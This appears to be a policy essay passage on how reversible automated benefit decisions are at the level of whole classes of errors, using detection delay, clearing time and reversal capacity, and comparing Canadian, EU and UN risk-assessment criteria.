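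Buying the reviewer from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested panels of AI judges on several sets of examples and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The pattern held in 73 other panels with different prompts, providers and types of model. Changing the kind of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster type of AI grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Some of these errors may reflect unclear instructions or disagreement among the human graders, but the data can't show which.

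Shared mistakes matter most before anyone knows about the flaw. Once the agency has found the flaw, staff can tell the AI reviewer how to treat bonuses and test it specifically on bonus files. If clerks check 500 of its corrections at random and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% are wrong, or about 360 in 60,000. AI is therefore much more promising for clearing a known backlog than for finding the flaw in the first place.

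### A limit on time instead of numbers

Bulk reversal seriously weakens the premise that reversals draw on limited shared resources. If people can put in H hours of work before the cases are past repair, and each case takes k hours to correct by hand, they can correct at most H/k cases. A rule that takes F hours to prepare and c hours per case to apply can reach (H − F)/c cases, which is a very large number when c is close to zero and the rule is ready in time. An agency with good records, a clear test and a simple remedy can therefore reverse a million decisions almost as easily as a thousand.

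Suppose, as before, that cases become harder to repair while they wait, so that every 300 days half of those still repairable pass beyond repair. If the agency applies its rule ten days after finding the flaw, it repairs about 49,500 cases in time, compared with 26,400 for the 50 clerks. The other 10,500 are already past repair. Even an instant reversal would come too late for 9,300 of them, because the model had been making mistakes for 150 days before anyone stopped it.

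Getting permission can take longer than writing the rule. Parliament acted on Horizon more than four years after the High Court's ruling, and the mass dismissals in Massachusetts came almost six years after the first allegations against Dookhan. If the benefit agency waited two years for authority to use its rule, it would repair only about 9,400 cases in time, far fewer than its clerks could repair if they started immediately.

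## How to judge reversibility when deciding what to delegate first

An agency that wants to score the reversibility of its benefit checks can start from official criteria. Canada, the European Union and the United Nations all consider reversibility when judging how serious a harm would be, but differ in how they connect it to the number of people affected.

### How Canada scores reversibility

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire when they automate an administrative decision. The May 2026 edition of this questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Twenty of these, worth up to 52 points, concern the decision's impact, including how reversible the impact is and how long it lasts. The risk score places the system on one of four levels, and higher levels have stricter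 requirements for outside review and human involvement. Departments also earn points for managing the risks, and earning at least 80% of those points lowers the risk score by 15%.

An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* tied impact levels more closely to reversibility. It described decisions with little impact as reversible and brief, and those with very high impact as irreversible and perpetual. In the current edition, reversibility and duration are two of several factors that affect the level.

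The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has no question about how many decisions the system will make. Departments rate the impact as reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible, and they can do so with either one wrong decision or 60,000 in mind. The closest it comes to volume is a question about the proportion of clients the system will cover. A system that covers all 2,000 clients of a small programme would get the top answer, while one that covers 500,000 of 5 million clients, or 10%, would get the bottom one.

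The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests repeating the assessment more often if service volumes are high or the system affects many clients. This could shorten the detection delay, but it doesn't change the score or the safeguards that depend on it.

Departments also report whether they are automating to reduce a backlog and whether the project will greatly affect staff numbers. Both answers are relevant to a department's capacity to reverse decisions, but no question covers how many wrong decisions the remaining staff could correct.

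Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is a completed assessment that used an older version of the form. When new information arrives about an unemployment benefit claim, an officer has to recalculate the benefit. The department had faced about 300,000 of these tasks a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. It trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so it could close the claims where nothing would change.

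The department reported that the model identified these claims with 90% accuracy. It wrote that, in the worst case, the model would miss someone who was owed more. It rated the impact "reversible" and "brief", which added one point each, and the system received the lowest rating, Level 1.

For a single claim, those answers are fair, because an officer can reopen the file and pay the difference. But if the department closed 200,000 claims and 10% of them should have stayed open, it would have 20,000 files to find and correct. Officers would recalculate any claim if the person asked, but the Level 1 rules did not require the department to notify people, so many might not know to ask.

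The model may still have been a good idea. The department planned random manual checks, which could expose a flaw, and closing the easy files would let officers reach underpaid people sooner. But the two answers about reversibility would have earned the same two points if the model had handled only 300 claims a year.

### The European and United Nations criteria

The European Commission can add new uses of AI to the EU's list of high-risk systems, which have to meet stricter rules. Article 7 of the EU AI Act sets out the criteria the Commission must consider, including how widely people use the system, how severe the harm could be and whether it could affect many people, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical solutions available.

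The European Union amended the Act in 2026, but these criteria did not change, as the amendments skip from Article 6 to Article 10. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, dates them to 27 July 2026. The main change for systems on the list is that the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.

Under Article 7, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, which is a sensible precaution. If losing a benefit damages a family's health, officials can't call the decision easily reversible just because a clerk could quickly restore the payments. The Commission must also consider whether people have effective redress, not counting claims for damages. This exclusion fits the distinction between reversing a harm and compensating for it.

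But the precaution is less useful for choosing between two systems that both harm people's health, because it treats a mistake as equally hard to reverse whether it affects 60 cases or 60,000. The criterion also mentions technical solutions but not the staff needed to apply them. The Commission has to take all the criteria into account, so it could still consider how the number of people affects reversibility, but the article doesn't require it to.

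The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, come closer to a class-level view. Under them, companies judge how severe a harm is by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its irremediability. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* defines irremediability by how easily those people could regain the rights they had before. Any one of the three can make a harm severe.

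The United Nations' guide to these principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), says that the greater the scale or scope of a harm, the harder it often is to remedy. It advises companies that can't address every harm at once to start with the most severe, or with those that delay would make impossible to remedy. This is very close to the argument about the benefit agency, though the guide offers no way to calculate how much harder a remedy becomes as more people are affected.

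### What separate scores miss

Suppose an assessor gives each system one to four points for how hard it is to reverse a single decision and one to four points for how many people the system affects, then adds the two scores. One agency's system could make 60,000 mistakes that a computer can correct overnight with one rule. Another agency's system could make 60,000 mistakes that clerks have to correct by hand over 600 days. A clerk at either agency can reverse any single mistake in a morning, so both systems score 1 + 4 = 5.

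If the assessor scored the reversibility of the whole class, the system with the slow remedy might get four points instead of one, for a total of eight. Multiplying the original scores would not solve the problem, because both systems would then score four. The assessor needs to know how the agency would correct the mistakes, and neither score contains that information.

Points are also hard to interpret. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that Canadian officials set the points for a question by judging its importance relative to the others. That is a reasonable way to decide how much scrutiny a project needs. But to judge reversibility, a planner most needs to know how long families will wait, and can't tell from a score of five whether that will be a week or two years.

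### A class-level assessment

An agency could estimate that wait directly. The procedure below follows from the argument about shared errors and limited capacity, but it is not an established standard.

1. Draw the class around the shared cause of error. Include every decision that the same model or rule makes, whichever office issues it. If several systems rely on the same faulty data, treat them as one class for that fault. The same goes for decisions that people make from shared data, such as HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions.
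2. Estimate the daily volume, v, at full operation. A pilot's volume will make the class look much easier to reverse.
3. Estimate the error rate, e, for a plausible serious flaw. The model's average error rate can hide a flaw that appears only in some months or for some families.
4. Estimate the detection delay, D, by listing each stage between the first wrong decision and the moment the model stops. Include the time managers will spend deciding whether the problem is real.
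5. Measure the reversal capacity, μ, by timing staff on real files. Count only people who would still be free to correct files if the model were off.
6. List the dependants: who receives each decision, what they do with it and how the agency would tell them that it was wrong.
7. Estimate the repair window, or how long people can usually wait before they lose something the agency can't restore.

The number of wrong decisions at detection is v × e × D, so

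clearing time = (v × e × D) / μ.

The clearing time starts only when the agency finds the flaw. If staff correct the oldest cases first, the first person affected has waited about D days, and the last waits for the whole clearing time. The waits in between change evenly from one figure to the other, so

longest wait = the larger of D and the clearing time.

If the longest wait exceeds the repair window, the agency should expect some losses that it can't reverse.

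Clearing wrong decisions can take much longer when other decisions depend on them. If each wrong benefit decision has led to eight others, and a clerk spends 15 minutes on each of those, each correction takes six hours instead of four. Clearing 60,000 cases would then take 900 days instead of 600, or longer if the other offices don't act as soon as the clerk contacts them.

### Two classes compared

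Suppose the agency could delegate either of two kinds of decision. Class A covers unusual claims, such as those from self-employed parents with irregular earnings. A model would make 50 of these decisions a day and get 4% wrong. Correcting each mistake takes a skilled caseworker two days, and the agency has ten caseworkers. Class B covers routine income checks. Each mistake takes one of the agency's 50 clerks half a day to correct.

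| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 50 | 20,000 |
| Share wrong | 4% | 2% |
| Detection delay | 30 days | 150 days |
| Wrong decisions at detection | 60 | 60,000 |
| Corrections per day | 5 | 100 |
| Clearing time | 12 days | 600 days |
| Corrected within 30 days of detection | 100% | 5% |
| Longest wait | 30 days | 600 days |

A planner who looked at single decisions would delegate Class B first, because the model makes half as many mistakes per decision there and each mistake takes a quarter of the time to fix. But Class A should go first when each class is judged as a whole, because its caseworkers could correct every mistake within 12 days of finding the flaw.

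The difference is even larger if families can't wait long. Suppose each family suffers lasting harm after 60 days without its benefit. The caseworkers would reach every Class A family in time. In Class B, 400 families would reach the 60-day limit each day, and the clerks could help only 100 of them. In the 60 days after finding the flaw, the clerks would save at most 6,000 families, and the other 54,000 would suffer lasting harm.

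This comparison leaves out the benefits of delegation. Delegating Class B would save the work of hundreds of clerks, far more than delegating Class A. An agency might therefore delegate B despite the risk, or delegate part of it.

Bulk reversal could also change which class to delegate first. If the agency could correct Class B with one rule, it could clear all 60,000 cases about 11 days after finding the flaw, slightly faster than the caseworkers could clear Class A. But the first families would already have waited 150 days by then, so delegating B would still be riskier than delegating A if families can wait only 60 days.

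### Capping the volume or finding the flaw sooner

Suppose the agency wants to be able to clear Class B within 30 days. Its 50 clerks can correct 3,000 cases in that time. The agency can stay within this limit by limiting the model to 1,000 decisions a day, since 1,000 × 2% × 150 = 3,000. Or it can keep the full volume of 20,000 decisions a day and find the flaw in 7.5 days, since 20,000 × 2% × 7.5 is also 3,000.

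The two options have the same clearing time, but faster detection can protect more families. With the cap, the first families still wait 150 days for anyone to notice. If lasting harm begins after 60 days, the clerks can save at most 1,200 of the 3,000 families with the cap, compared with all 3,000 with detection in 7.5 days.

A cap is also expensive, because clerks would have to make the other 19,000 decisions a day. At 30 decisions each, the agency would need about 630 clerks. Faster detection could cost much less. If checkers recognise the flaw after 3,000 checks, as in the earlier example, about 13 clerks making 400 checks a day between them would find it in 7.5 days.

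But those 13 clerks help only if the flaw is visible in the files and managers stop the model at once. If managers take another ten days to accept the finding, the model makes 4,000 more wrong decisions, and by then the backlog is more than twice the limit. The checks would also miss a flaw that appears only after several months.

A cap is therefore most useful when the agency doesn't trust itself to notice a flaw. It must apply to the whole class, though, because if ten offices each limit the same model to 1,000 decisions a day, a single flaw can still affect 10,000.

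### Other ways to make a class easier to reverse

The agency could write to each family when it decides to stop their money, then wait 30 days before stopping it. When it found the flaw after 150 days, 12,000 of the 60,000 wrong stops would not yet have taken effect, and it could cancel them before those families missed a payment. The letters might also expose the flaw sooner. If a quarter of the wrongly affected families objected, the agency would receive 100 objections a day about bonuses, a much clearer signal than four appeals.

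The drawback is that 1,200 families a day who don't qualify would each receive an extra month's benefit, costing $720,000 a day, or $108 million over 150 days. If the letters didn't lead to earlier detection, the agency would pay $9,000 for each of the 12,000 families it protected. A delay is easier to justify when the decision saves little money each day or could cause severe harm, such as eviction.

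Staged release, in which the agency starts with a small share of decisions and gradually adds more, is usually cheaper. If the agency started with 200 decisions a day and checked them all, it would recognise the flaw after 15 days and have only 60 wrong decisions to correct, which would take 50 clerks less than a day. If it relied on complaints instead, the small number of cases could make the flaw harder to notice. The model would make 600 wrong decisions in 150 days, but if one affected family in a hundred appealed, the agency would receive only six appeals.

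A trial has to resemble the full service more closely than HMRC's Child Benefit pilot did, and even then it can miss a seasonal flaw. If most employers pay bonuses in December, a trial that ends in September may not reveal a flaw in how the service handles them.

Good records make it quicker to find the affected cases and may allow bulk reversal. Canada's questionnaire covers this well, since departments must report whether they will record every decision and the exact version of the system used. Employment and Social Development Canada answered yes to both for its recalculation model, but the model couldn't produce reasons for its decisions. The department could therefore have listed every claim that a faulty version closed, but it might have struggled to identify which ones were closed wrongly. An agency should also keep the information the model used and a list of everyone who received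 the result. This is cheap compared with employing clerks, though storing personal data for longer creates privacy risks.

Reserve staff are more useful for small classes than for large ones. To correct 60,000 cases in 30 days, the agency would need 1,000 clerks, more than the 670 needed to make all the decisions by hand. If it found the flaw within 30 days, it would have 12,000 cases to correct and need 200 clerks. That is still a large team to keep available for an error that may never happen. The agency could give these clerks other work that can wait, such as routine audits, to keep up their skills.

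The agency can test whether these arrangements work by rehearsing a reversal. It could pick several hundred past decisions, pretend they were wrong, and time every step short of changing a payment, including finding the files, getting legal authority and contacting other offices. The rehearsal can reveal a missing record or a slow approval before families depend on a real reversal, though a test of this size can't prove that the agency could handle 60,000 cases.

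### Whether people would do better

People accumulate errors too. British officials applied faulty guidance on carers' earnings for more than ten years, with no AI involved. Their decisions formed a class, just as a model's would, because they followed the same rule. An agency should assess its existing process in the same way before it rejects a model.

The result may favour the model, even for Class B. Suppose clerks get 1% of the 20,000 daily decisions wrong, independently of each other, and 1% of the wronged families appeal. Each day the agency corrects two of the 200 mistakes and never finds the other 198. Over 750 days, about 148,500 families permanently lose their benefit.

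The flawed model makes 60,000 wrong decisions in the first 150 days, and the clerks correct them over the next 600. If lasting harm begins after 60 days, at least 54,000 families suffer it. The clerks' scattered mistakes still harm more than twice as many people. This comparison assumes that the model has no other flaws during the 750 days and that the agency can identify everyone affected. If the model had a new flaw of the same size every 150 days, the clerks would be the better choice.

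The assessment can help an agency decide what to delegate first, how fast to expand delegation and what to prepare, but it can't establish that the agency should leave a class of decisions to people. It also gives the agency a reason to audit its clerks' decisions, because there may be nobody looking for their mistakes.

### What it costs to wait

When an agency delegates slowly, it gives up savings and some families wait longer for decisions. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a way to weigh such drawbacks in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits are uncertain and nobody can restore the area afterwards. If people will know more later, developing now destroys the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher argued that whoever decides should count this loss against developing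 now, even if they don't mind taking risks.

Suppose the benefit agency thinks there is an 80% chance that its model is sound. If so, full delegation would save $30 million in each of the next two half-years. If the model has a serious flaw, full delegation would cause $150 million of irreversible harm before the agency stopped it. The average value of delegating everything now is

0.8 × $60 million − 0.2 × $150 million = $18 million.

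This is positive, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits would favour going ahead. But suppose a small trial in the first half-year would reveal any serious flaw at negligible cost. The agency could then delegate everything in the second half-year only if the model proved sound. The average value of this plan is

0.8 × $30 million = $24 million.

The trial is worth $6 million more than immediate delegation, although it gives up half a year of savings. If the possible harm were $100 million, immediate delegation would be worth $28 million and would be the better choice.

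Waiting is valuable here only because the agency learns something. If it did nothing for six months, it would face the same 20% risk with only one half-year of savings left to gain. Delegating then would lose $6 million on average, so the agency would do better not to delegate and would gain nothing. In Arrow and Fisher's example, people can learn about the natural area while leaving it alone, but an agency learns about its model mainly by using it. Their argument therefore supports a small start more than a long pause.

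Delay can also cause irreversible harm. The Canadian department had a large backlog of recalculations, and some of the people in it may have been owed money. If a family loses its home while waiting for an officer, keeping the work with officers has closed off options too. An agency should count such losses both when it considers delegating the work and when it considers keeping it with officers.

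### Guesses made before deployment

Perhaps the most practical objection is that nobody knows the error rate or detection delay of a system that isn't running yet. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledges that risks are difficult to anticipate fully during development, but it instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the true one. A department that knows less about its system may therefore get a lower risk score. A class-level assessment should instead use a pessimistic figure until the agency has evidence for a better one.

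Rough guesses can be enough to rank classes. Suppose the agency was too optimistic about Class A, and the true error rate and detection delay are twice its estimates, while reversal capacity is half. The clearing time would rise from 12 days to 96, still far below Class B's 600. The order would change only if the agency had also been too pessimistic about B by a factor of two on all three, which would bring B down to 75 days. When two classes are closer than this, the assessment can't reliably separate them, and the agency should choose on other grounds.

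The agency can also rely on fewer guesses. If its checkers need about 60 examples to recognise a flaw and always check 2% of decisions, the model will make roughly 3,000 wrong decisions before they recognise it, however many cases it handles a day. Fifty clerks can correct that many in 30 days. The agency still has to estimate how many examples its checkers need, but it can test that estimate before launch by planting known errors in a set of old files.

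The organization can't test as easily how long managers will hesitate to stop a popular model when doing so would leave clerks with 20,000 decisions a day. It can reduce that uncertainty by specifying, before launch, who may stop the model and how many similar errors will require a stop.
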